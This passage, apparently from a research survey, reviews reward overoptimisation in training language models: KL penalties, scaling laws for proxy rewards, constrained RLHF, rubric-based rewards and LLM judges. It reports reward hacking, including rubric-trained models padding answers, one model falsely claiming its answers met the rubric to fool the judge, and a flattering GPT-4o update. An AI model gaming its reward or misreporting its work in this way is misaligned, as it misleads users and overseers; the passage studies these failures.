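Here β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, a program often charges it word by word:

penalty for word t ≈ β × (log p_new(wₜ | …) − log p_old(wₜ | …))

Suppose the original model gave "tower" a probability of 0.02 at some point in a reply, and the trained model gives it 0.4. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 3.0. With β at 0.1, the penalty for the word is 0.30, almost as large as the whole coverage reward of 0.326 for the storm reply.

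Supervised training preserves the ability to write like the people in the dataset, but it may do little for other kinds of text. The teacher bots were trained on human conversations about Wikipedia topics, which may be why the coherence-only bot stayed readable on Wikipedia passages but not on news or abstracts. A KL penalty works on any prompt, but it preserves the original model's faults along with its grammar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that when the reward comes from a trained model, the penalty also helps by keeping replies close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

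The KL penalty also has an exact solution. If training could find the best possible model, each reply's probability would be

p_new(reply) = p_old(reply) × exp(R(reply) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original lighthouse bot is ten times as likely to give the whale oil reply as the storm reply, and a trillion times as likely to give it as the scrambled reply. The storm reply's coverage reward is higher than the whale oil reply's by 0.142, and the scrambled reply's is higher by 0.178.

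| β | Whale oil reply compared with storm reply | Whale oil reply compared with scrambled reply |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 10 times as likely | 1 trillion times as likely |
| 0.1 | 2.4 times as likely | 170 billion times as likely |
| 0.05 | 0.6 times as likely | 28 billion times as likely |

The scrambled reply would not score as well as the whale oil reply until β fell to about 0.006. A KL penalty therefore protects well against gibberish but poorly against a fluent sentence that ignores the question. The supervised restraint had a similar effect in the teacher-bot experiment, where the coverage-only bot stayed readable but often failed to answer the user. The third view can explain a loss of readability much better than a loss of coherence.

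### Does it happen with any score?

Even a reward for fluent-looking text can make a model's output less natural. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to continue Wikipedia articles, rewarding text to which a frozen copy of the original model gave a high probability. The trained model's log-probability averaged −0.19 per token, equivalent to a typical probability of 83%. That is higher than real Wikipedia text gets, but the output was repetitive and unnatural. People use unexpected words, and a text in which every word is easy to predict may just be repeating itself.

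But this score was faulty too, so the result also fits the second view. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) comes closer to separating the two views, because its reward came from a program that checked whether answers were correct. A mistake in the training procedure can evidently do harm even when the score is sound. Some ways of estimating the KL penalty pushed the weights in a systematically wrong direction, which could make training unstable or cause the model to collapse. Methods without this bias produced better models on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

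Optimising a score does not always make a model's language less natural. Rita and colleagues rewarded Llama-2-7B for positive film reviews. Without a KL penalty, the reward came close to its maximum and naturalness, as judged by a larger language model, fell almost to 0. A penalty with β at 0.1 raised naturalness to 0.73. They also trained a similar model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model that had learned from human preferences. Without a KL penalty, the summarising model's naturalness was 0.98, slightly above the original model's 0.94. They think the quality of that reward model may have prevented a loss of naturalness.

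### How far a model can move before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation. Human evaluation would have taken too many ratings, so they replaced it with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised replies for a proxy's score and checked them with the gold model.

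They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured each method's distance from the original model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, this KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 replies and 10 for the best of 60,000.

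With the original model's gold score set to 0, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

In both methods, a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it, though their values differ between the two. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), halfway to the point where it has all been lost. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), about 37% of the way to that point. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

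Larger proxy models delayed the fall in the gold score. Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same as the proxy grew, while b shrank smoothly. If a is 1, cutting b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the highest gold score from 1.8 to 3.1. More training data for the proxy also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxy did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from being trained against the proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

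Two of these findings don't fit the third view well. Best-of-n sampling never changes the language model's weights, so the original model wrote every reply that the proxy scored highest. The gold score still fell, which shows that optimizing a faulty score can do harm even when training hasn't made the model less fluent. However, best-of-n sampling would be very unlikely to produce the fragments in the Jenson Button summary unless the original model already wrote that way. Because the gold model gives only one overall score, the experiment can't show how much of the fall under reinforcement learning came from a loss of readability.

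The other awkward finding is that the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. A stronger penalty only made the model stop at a shorter distance, whereas a better reward model raised the gold score at every distance. The researchers warn that the result for the penalty may be sensitive to the training settings.

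### Stopping each score at its proxy point

With two scores, stopping early is harder, because one may already be doing harm while the other is still useful. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied this in dialogue. They trained GPT-2 to supply the next reply in conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of human dialogues. They used two rewards:

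- METEOR, which compares the model's reply with the one a person gave, counting matching words and synonyms and taking account of phrasing
- intent, which is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as "inform" or "question", and 0 otherwise

They first trained on each of the two rewards separately, with no KL penalty and five runs per reward. For both rewards, a separate evaluation score rose at first and then fell while the reward kept increasing. They call the reward's value at the evaluation score's peak its proxy point.

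Training on either reward also changes the other, so the best stopping point for one may depend on the other. To find a joint proxy point, Moskovitz and colleagues plotted the evaluation score against both rewards and fitted a smooth surface. The surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These values differed from the proxy points they had found for each reward alone, and they were a prediction, since no run had produced that combination.

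They then used these values as targets. The most successful method, which they call ξ-PPO, keeps the model as close as possible to the original while holding both rewards at their targets. In simplified form, training maximises

−KL(trained model ‖ original model) + μ₁ × (METEOR − 0.23) + μ₂ × (intent − 0.48)

The multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ replace the fixed weights of a weighted sum, and the program adjusts them throughout training. If METEOR is at 0.20, μ₁ rises and training puts more emphasis on METEOR. If METEOR reaches 0.25, μ₁ falls and can become negative, in which case training pushes METEOR back down.

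Moskovitz and colleagues compared five methods, all built on PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that limits the size of each update.

| Method | What training aims for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | The highest weighted sum, with a KL penalty | Lower evaluation score than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| PPO-SAT | Both rewards at their targets, using fixed weights | Lower evaluation score than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
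| All-PPO | The highest weighted sum, with neither reward above its target | Rewards stayed below their targets; lower evaluation score than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| μ-PPO | The smallest KL divergence, with both rewards at or above their targets | Second-highest evaluation score; intent overshot its target |
| ξ-PPO | The smallest KL divergence, with both rewards at their targets | Highest evaluation score, by a small margin; rewards roughly hit their targets |

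The comparison was reasonably fair because PPO and PPO-SAT each used the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number it took to find the proxy points. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO held up better than PPO, whose weights they had tuned for the shorter run.

The results depended on the exact targets. With targets 10% lower, the evaluation score rose faster but levelled off sooner. With targets 10% higher, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, which lowered the evaluation score. The joint proxy point also worked better than the two single ones. To avoid the ten preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues tried a version that searches for good targets during a single, longer run. It performed well with much less computation overall, but it still needed the evaluation score during training.

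That "true" score was an average of six automatic metrics. Three measured overlap with the human reply, and the other three how varied and how long the model's replies were. Moskovitz and colleagues chose them because the average rose and then fell under both rewards, and they did not intend it as a model of human preferences. None of the six directly checks grammar or whether a reply answers the previous speaker. The experiment therefore shows how to stop before a known fall in the average, but people might not have noticed that fall, and they might not have preferred the ξ-PPO replies.

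A later test of constrained training was less favourable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model and scored the results with a gold model. The constraint held the proxy score near its target, but the gold score kept changing. Holding the proxy score steady does not guarantee steady quality, because two models can have the same proxy score and differ in quality.

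The multipliers can also make training unstable, as happened with All-PPO. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain why with a simple game in which one player adjusts x to raise the product xy and the other adjusts y to lower it:

x_new = x + αy, y_new = y − αx

The solution is x = y = 0, but each step multiplies the squared distance from it by 1 + α², so the players spiral outwards. With α at 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps. In constrained training, the model and the multipliers can likewise keep adjusting to each other without settling. Standard methods guarantee only that the average over the whole run approaches the solution, but developers release the model from the last step. Li, Ju and Shroff add a prediction of the next move to each update. They prove that the last step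 then converges to the solution if training can choose any possible policy, and comes close to it for a neural network.

### Retraining the reward model

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted also predict how much the remedy Pang and colleagues described, retraining the reward model repeatedly on new judgements, should help. Dividing the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds bd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69bd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29bd. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

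Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a small language model and a gold model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences, though a little overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, roughly in line with the formula.

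The best results came from pooling the judgements from all rounds and restarting the language model from its supervised version each time. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although restarting with the same sampling method produced steady gains. They attributed this to the model's output becoming less varied, which left little variation for further training to learn from. This supports the third view, because a better reward model could not undo the damage already in the weights. But restarting each time with an improved reward model prevented most of the damage, as the second view would predict.

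### When the restraint also blocks improvement

The main objection to a KL penalty is that it measures how much a model has changed, regardless of whether it has improved. The baseline teacher bot handled research abstracts badly. A version that explained them well would have to write quite differently, and the penalty would penalize every difference. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes the same dilemma. The penalty helps prevent incoherent text, but it also limits how much the model can learn.

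*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty score without correcting the score. Several recent systems omit it, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four studies that got better performance with β set to 0. Reasoning models trained without the penalty often have rewards that check an answer against fixed rules. A model can safely move further from its starting point when its score is hard to raise without improving the output. ROUGE is easy to raise that way, so a developer who trains on it has much more reason to keep a restraint.

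A more selective restraint might block fewer good changes. Dai and colleagues penalise only words that are unlikely in their position, given the reward model's training data. In their tests, the proxy agreed with the gold model on which of two replies was better 75.9% of the time when the replies contained no such words, but only 58.1% of the time when they did. Guessing would give 50%. Their method reached higher gold scores than an ordinary KL penalty, and the model could move further from the original before quality fell. The method requires a reward model that is accurate on familiar text, and it cannot be applied directly to ROUGE, a formula with no training data.

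Rita and colleagues changed the target instead. They reward a reply for scoring close to what a human reply to the same prompt scores:

reward = −(R(model's reply) − R(human reply))²

With this method, the model gains nothing by exceeding the human score, so it has less incentive to exploit the reward model. When one reward measured summary quality and another measured brevity, the method brought both rewards close to human levels without tuning the reward weights. The summaries averaged 39 tokens, compared with 40 for the human ones, and scored 0.96 for naturalness. The method needs a human reply for every training prompt.

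Training a teacher bot to match human coverage scores, rather than maximize coverage, would at least remove the incentive to recite the entire passage. When a person stops to explain what whale oil is, that reply gets a low coverage score, and the bot would get the most reward for scoring equally low. But it could match that score just as well with a dull or irrelevant remark.

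## Fourth view: one overall judgement should replace separate scores

On the fourth view, the teacher bot's problems began when its designers scored the qualities of a good reply separately. A person choosing between two replies judges which is more useful, without calculating a weighted sum of coverage and coherence scores. A reward learned from many such choices would reflect the balance people want, so no engineer would have to set β to 0.7.

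An overall judgement could also weigh coverage differently from one message to the next, which a fixed weight can't do. Coverage could count for nearly everything when a user types "Tell me more", and for much less when the user asks what whale oil is.

### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Lambert describes the usual recipe in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow requests, collect people's choices between pairs of replies and fit a reward model to them, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number, r, for each reply. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two of these numbers into a prediction about which reply a person will choose:

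P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Fitting minimises the sum of −log P(chosen reply beats rejected reply) over all comparisons.

Suppose ten people compare two replies to the question about what the Marden lighthouse's lamp burned, and eight prefer the whale oil reply to the storm reply. The best fit makes the whale oil reply's reward higher by log(8/2), or 1.39, because the formula then gives a probability of 0.8 that a person prefers it. The loss is 0.22 for each person who chose the whale oil reply and 1.61 for each who chose the storm reply, so less probable choices have a larger effect on the rewards.

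Now suppose seven out of ten people prefer the copied sentence "Its lamp burned whale oil until 1902" to the whale oil reply. That puts the copied sentence log(7/3), or 0.85, above the whale oil reply and 2.23 above the storm reply. The formula then predicts that 90% of people would choose the copied sentence over the storm reply, although nobody has compared the two.

Under the ROUGE-1 reward, the storm reply was ahead of the whale oil reply by 0.142. Under the learned reward it is well behind, and nobody had to set a weight for answering the question. But the balance between answering the question and other qualities still depends on who made the comparisons and what their instructions were. An 8–2 split might mean that everyone has a mild preference or that two groups of users want opposite things, and the formula fits the same number in both cases.

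### ROUGE against a learned reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of reward in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, using models built at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries and trained a reward model to predict which summary people preferred.

They then used best-of-n sampling, selecting the candidate summary of each post that scored highest on either ROUGE or the reward model. As the number of candidates grew, the summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level of human preference, than those selected by the reward model. Best-of-n sampling does not train the language model further, so the difference came from the scores.

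Reinforcement learning on the reward model also did well, with one overall reward improving several qualities at once. People rated the resulting summaries higher than the supervised model's on coverage, accuracy and readability (which the researchers called coherence), with the largest gain in coverage. Some of the advantage came from length, because the new summaries were longer than the human-written ones. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred them to the human summaries by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%.

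Optimising too hard against the reward model undid the gains. Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty step by step and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. Human preference rose at first and then fell, while the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores ran opposite to human choices, and the most heavily optimised summaries were barely grammatical run-on sentences full of slang and question marks. Gao and colleagues later fitted curves to this kind of decline. A learned reward was a much better proxy for human judgement than ROUGE, but it was still imperfect.

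Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the main result with openly available models. Response quality improved with model size, and their versions with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released.

### Language models as judges, with and without a checklist

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so many developers now use a language model as the judge. The model is given the conversation and either grades one reply, say from 1 to 10, or picks the better of two.

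A judge may also receive a rubric, a checklist of criteria written for that particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for questions in medicine and science, using reference answers as a guide. They tested two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the first, the judge checks each item separately and a program computes a weighted share:

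reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the reply meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are errors to avoid. In the second method, the judge reads the whole list and gives the reply one grade from 1 to 10.

A rubric for the question about the lighthouse lamp might have four items:

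- says what the lamp burned (essential)
- says that the lamp changed in 1902 (important)
- mentions the storm of 1938 (optional)
- says nothing false (pitfall)

"The keepers burned whale oil" meets the first and last items and scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. "The lamp changed in 1902, and a storm destroyed the tower in 1938" meets the other two, avoids the pitfall, and also scores 0.66. A judge who graded the reply as a whole would probably notice that the second one doesn't answer the question.

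Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with several of these rewards. One experiment used 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested the resulting models on 1,000 others. A judge with no rubric and no reference answer produced a model that scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric and asking for one overall grade raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%.

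This counts against the simplest version of the fourth view, in which a judge needs only its overall impression. However, HealthBench scores answers against rubrics, which may favour models trained on rubrics. Across Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, grading the whole list also did better overall than adding up the items. They call fixed sums brittle, though easier to interpret.

### Long answers that tick many items

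A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a checklist. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains this way and whether its answers improve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and summed the rubric items to get the reward. Three stronger language models from different companies then judged the results.

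Part of the trouble was that GPT-4o-mini, when used as the checker during training, increasingly gave the model credit it didn't deserve. At the start, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the newly credited items, and by the end they rejected 65%. The checker typically erred by accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part item, or by treating something as stated when the answer only implied it. With a better checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

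But accurate marking did not solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with the better checker against the original. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges did not have the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
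|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight went to items that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to items about avoiding something or being correct. During training, the share of inclusion items the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the other items fell slightly. Answers that met more inclusion items also tended to be longer and make more factual claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation because they did not rewrite the rubrics to see whether the effect would disappear.

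### Adding up the items or grading the whole list

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is a more direct test, because it kept the wording of the medical rubrics fixed and changed only how the program combined the items. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and scored the results on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set was specific to each case and resembled the training rubrics. The other, which training never used, measured whether the answer got the main decision right for that user, for example by telling them clearly that they need emergency care. The researchers call this second score appropriateness.

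| Reward | Case-specific score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Items added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Items added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Items in groups, each counting only if the answer meets every item in it | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Whole list graded at once | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training the model on the sum of the item scores raised the score that resembled this reward but halved appropriateness. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

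The researchers also edited the original model's answers to 300 cases, without any training, to see what raised or lowered the summed reward. Naming a relevant item without saying anything useful about it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore leave out the main advice and still raise its reward by adding one medical term.

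Grading the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness and also gave a higher case-specific score than summing separate scores. Shortening the answers recovered almost none of the loss, so length was more a symptom than a cause. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to keep the model from learning much.

This is good evidence for grading a reply as a whole, but even the best of these rewards left appropriateness well below the original model's 54.1. The method also helped less in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost under the summed reward. In dialogue, the model lost 7.1 points under the summed reward, and whole-list grading did better in all three training runs. In writing, the summed reward raised appropriateness by 16 points, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain.

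The medical result has since recurred on a larger model. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), NAVER, a Korean internet company, compared the two methods while building a medical model with 31 billion parameters. Adding up the items gave a score of 56.2 on HealthBench's hardest questions, and grading the whole list gave 50.5. But adding up the items also made the answers about twice as long. With a length penalty, its score fell to 3.8, while the score from grading the whole list fell to 31.9.

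The team's explanation is that a judge grading the whole list stops raising the grade once an answer is good enough, whereas a sum rewards every additional item the answer meets. The model trained on the sum met 89.6% of the positive items in its training rubrics, compared with 72.9% for the model trained on whole-list grades. The team chose whole-list grading for its final recipe, even though its unadjusted score was lower.

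### What an overall score hides

The main objection to an overall reward is that it hides the trade-off without removing it, so nobody can see or adjust it. Suppose a teacher bot's overall reward rises from 1.0 to 1.3. The bot may have gained on both coverage and coherence, or it may have gained 0.6 from coverage and lost 0.3 from coherence. Mahmoud and colleagues had to ask their judges for separate ratings to find that conciseness had collapsed while completeness rose.

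In a medical experiment, Ryu and colleagues tested a reward based on overall preference, in addition to rewards based on coverage and precision. A language model compared each new answer with one from the original model, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together. The reward was 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The model trained on this reward beat the original in 65.4% of comparisons by a different judge, whereas the model trained on checklist coverage alone had almost always lost.

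However, the model trained with the overall judge covered only 27.5% of the checklist, while the model trained on coverage and precision together covered 32.5% and won about as often. A developer who wanted more coverage could raise β slightly in the combined reward, but would have to rewrite the overall judge's instructions without knowing whether coverage would increase. The human comparisons by Wu and colleagues also slightly favoured separate rewards over an overall one.

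Overall judgements also have biases. Gunjal and colleagues, summarising earlier work, say that preference reward models tend to overfit to length, formatting and the habits of the people who made the comparisons. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues already showed a bias towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. Such biases can also affect a model's manner, as when a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

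*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) argues on these grounds that rubric rewards are easier to interpret than overall preference models and less prone to overoptimisation. The first claim is clearly right, since a developer can see which items a reply met. The second is harder to reconcile with the medical results, where training on summed rubric scores led to longer answers that judges without the rubric liked less.

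A language-model judge can still be misled by the text it grades, even when it uses a rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that learned to claim that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation. The judge could still give these answers high scores. A search for such phrases flagged 3,082 of the 4,096 answers in one batch. By that stage, 41.2% of prompts had full marks for all eight of their answers. Group-based training relies on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so the rubric scores provided no training signal on those prompts.

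### Qualities nobody thought to measure

Defenders of an overall judgement reply that separate scores cover only the faults somebody anticipated. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that rubric writers can fairly easily list the facts a good answer should include, but that it is much harder to list all the ways an answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong. The teacher bots had the same problem on a smaller scale, since neither reward checked whether a reply was true. Someone comparing the coherence-only bot's false reply about Concorde with a correct one might have rejected it without being told to look for false statements.

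But they would have needed to know the facts. A person who hasn't read the passage can't tell that a fluent reply is false, or that the bot has left out half of what it was supposed to teach. For a teacher bot, the user's preference is a poor measure of coverage. The judge has to see the passage and, in a longer conversation, the earlier turns too, since a reply that skips a fact may be fine if the bot returns to it later.

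The medical experiments suggest that overall judgements are useful for finding problems and separate scores for measuring them. Overall comparisons exposed padding and false statements that the checklists had missed, and Ryu and colleagues could then build a separate measure of these problems.

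## Do large language models escape the trade-off?

The 2022 teacher bot made mistakes when it reworded a passage. A more capable model might put the same facts in its own words and still answer the user. The losses in coherence should shrink as models improve if they came from weak models, but some conflict should remain if coverage and coherence compete for limited space.

Most of the relevant experiments from 2025 and 2026 used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These models are 20 to 60 times the size of the teacher bot but far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the experiments only partly test whether large language models escape the trade-off.

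### A tutor rewarded for its student's success

The closest modern counterpart to the teacher bot is a mathematics tutor. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on conversations with a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights stayed frozen, as in 2022. The student model could solve each of the 10,000 training problems on its own between 1% and 60% of the time.

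The tutor earned two rewards at the end of each conversation:

- Success: the student tries the problem several times, and the reward is the share of right answers.
- Teaching quality: a larger Qwen model checks whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it was helpful. It makes each check twice, and the conversation passes only if all four verdicts are favourable.

The total reward is the success score, minus a penalty λ if the conversation fails the teaching check. Suppose a tutor that states the answer has a success score of 1 but fails the check, while a tutor that only gives hints scores 0.75 and passes. With λ at 0.2, the tutor that states the answer still gets the higher reward (0.8 against 0.75). With λ at 0.5, its reward falls to 0.5, below the 0.75 for giving hints.

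In the results below, the solve gain is the rise in the student's success rate, in percentage points. The teaching score comes from a separate model that was not used in training.

| Tutor | Solve gain | Conversations that gave away the solution (%) | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 | −0.2 |
| Success only (λ = 0) | 36.2 | 89.5 | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 2.7 |
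| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Teaching quality only | 7.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Each tutor trained on a single reward ended up worse than the untrained model on the goal its reward left out. The success-only tutor gave away nearly every solution, and the teaching-only tutor's student improved less than the untrained model's student. The tutor trained with λ at 0.5 beat the untrained model on all three measures. Like the teacher bot, the model started well inside the Pareto front, and a combined reward improved every measure at first.

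After that, the goals conflicted. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowered solve gain by 5.3 points and the share of conversations that gave away the solution by 64 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered solve gain by another 9.7 points but lowered that share by only 20.

The intermediate steps were uneven, and the tutor with λ at 1.25 beat the one with λ at 1.0 on every measure, probably because of variation between training runs. The success score cannot exceed 1, so once λ reaches 1, a conversation that fails the teaching check cannot outscore one that passes. Raising λ further changes only how strongly training separates the two. *PEARL* (2026), which trains tutors to teach by asking questions, warns that the most variable reward is especially likely to dominate in long conversations.

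Part of the conflict comes from the success score. A student that has just read the solution can repeat it without learning anything, so the score rewards the tutor for giving the solution away. Testing the student on a new problem, as in *The Assistance Dilemma*, would avoid this. The success-only tutor's behaviour therefore supports the second view as well as the first.

The evidence here supports the third view less well. One of the trained tutors lost little of its general ability, scoring 86.1% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 86.8% before training. Supervised training on conversations that had passed the teaching check lowered the score more, to 79.5%.

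Unlike the teacher bot experiment, the tutor experiment shows a conflict between helping and teaching, not between coverage and coherence, because giving the answer is a coherent reply to a student who wants it. Models also played the student and the judges, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did not test the tutor on real students.

### Long answers that wander off the question

A study of factual answers comes closer to the original problem, because its rewards can favour true statements that ignore the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long answers from memory. A program split each answer into separate claims and used web searches to check them. If T is the number of claims and F the number that the search results support, then

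reward = F / (T + 1) + (detail weight) × log(1 + F) + (relevance weight) × J

The first term measures precision and the second rewards detail. J is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer over the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues call this term relevance, though the judge also considers general quality.

Several combinations were tested on six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, used as a separate judge, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

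| Reward | Detail weight | Relevance weight | Precision (%) | Correct facts per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

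Dropping relevance did the most harm. Without it, the model had the highest precision and many more correct facts than the original, but the judge preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that it had added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, then listed facts about immigration law. This is the same fault as answering a question about the lighthouse lamp with a sentence about the storm, but in a model more than 50 times the size of the teacher bot.

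Removing the reward for detail did much less harm. The model gave slightly fewer correct facts (29.0 against 32.8) but had a higher win rate, so Chen and colleagues used this version as their main model. They had warned that rewarding precision alone would encourage short answers, since it is easier to get one safe fact right than fifty, but in this test the precision-only model gave more correct facts than the original model. Every combination of rewards included precision.

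The weights help explain the last row. With a detail weight of 0.1, an answer can make up for losing the relevance bonus by including about 2.7 times as many correct facts at the same precision. With a weight of 0.01, it would need about 22,000 times as many.

The two models with modest weights and a relevance reward beat the original on precision, correct facts and win rate. But among the three models trained with a relevance reward, those that gave more facts won less often, so the trade-off was milder but had not disappeared. Chen and colleagues had no human ratings, because checking long answers by hand is expensive. Although a different model did the judging, their win rate measures something close to the relevance reward, so on its own it is weak evidence of readability. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another method for training factual answers, uses a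 separate preference reward and a length penalty to protect readability.

### Captions scored by question answering

Researchers have also used question-answering overlap to train models that describe images. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which can read both images and text, to write captions. Each caption was rewarded according to how well a second model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, could answer multiple-choice questions about the image using only the caption.

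The questions covered charts, documents and photographs, well beyond the names and dates of the older scores. To deal with guessing, Xing and colleagues kept a question only if a vision model answered it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, and they shuffled the answer options every time.

On a set of tests that also had a text-only model answer questions from captions, the average score rose from 39.9 to 48.3, matching a 72-billion-parameter model of the same family that had not had this training. Two rewards based on a model's overall rating of the caption did worse. One judge gave short captions higher scores, and training against it shortened them until the trained model wrote only ":description". The other gave long captions higher scores, and the trained model filled its captions with irrelevant text.

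Question answering had a cost too, which appeared when researchers at Apple tested the finished model for *BalCapRL*. They also trained the same starting model with three rewards of their own and removed one at a time:

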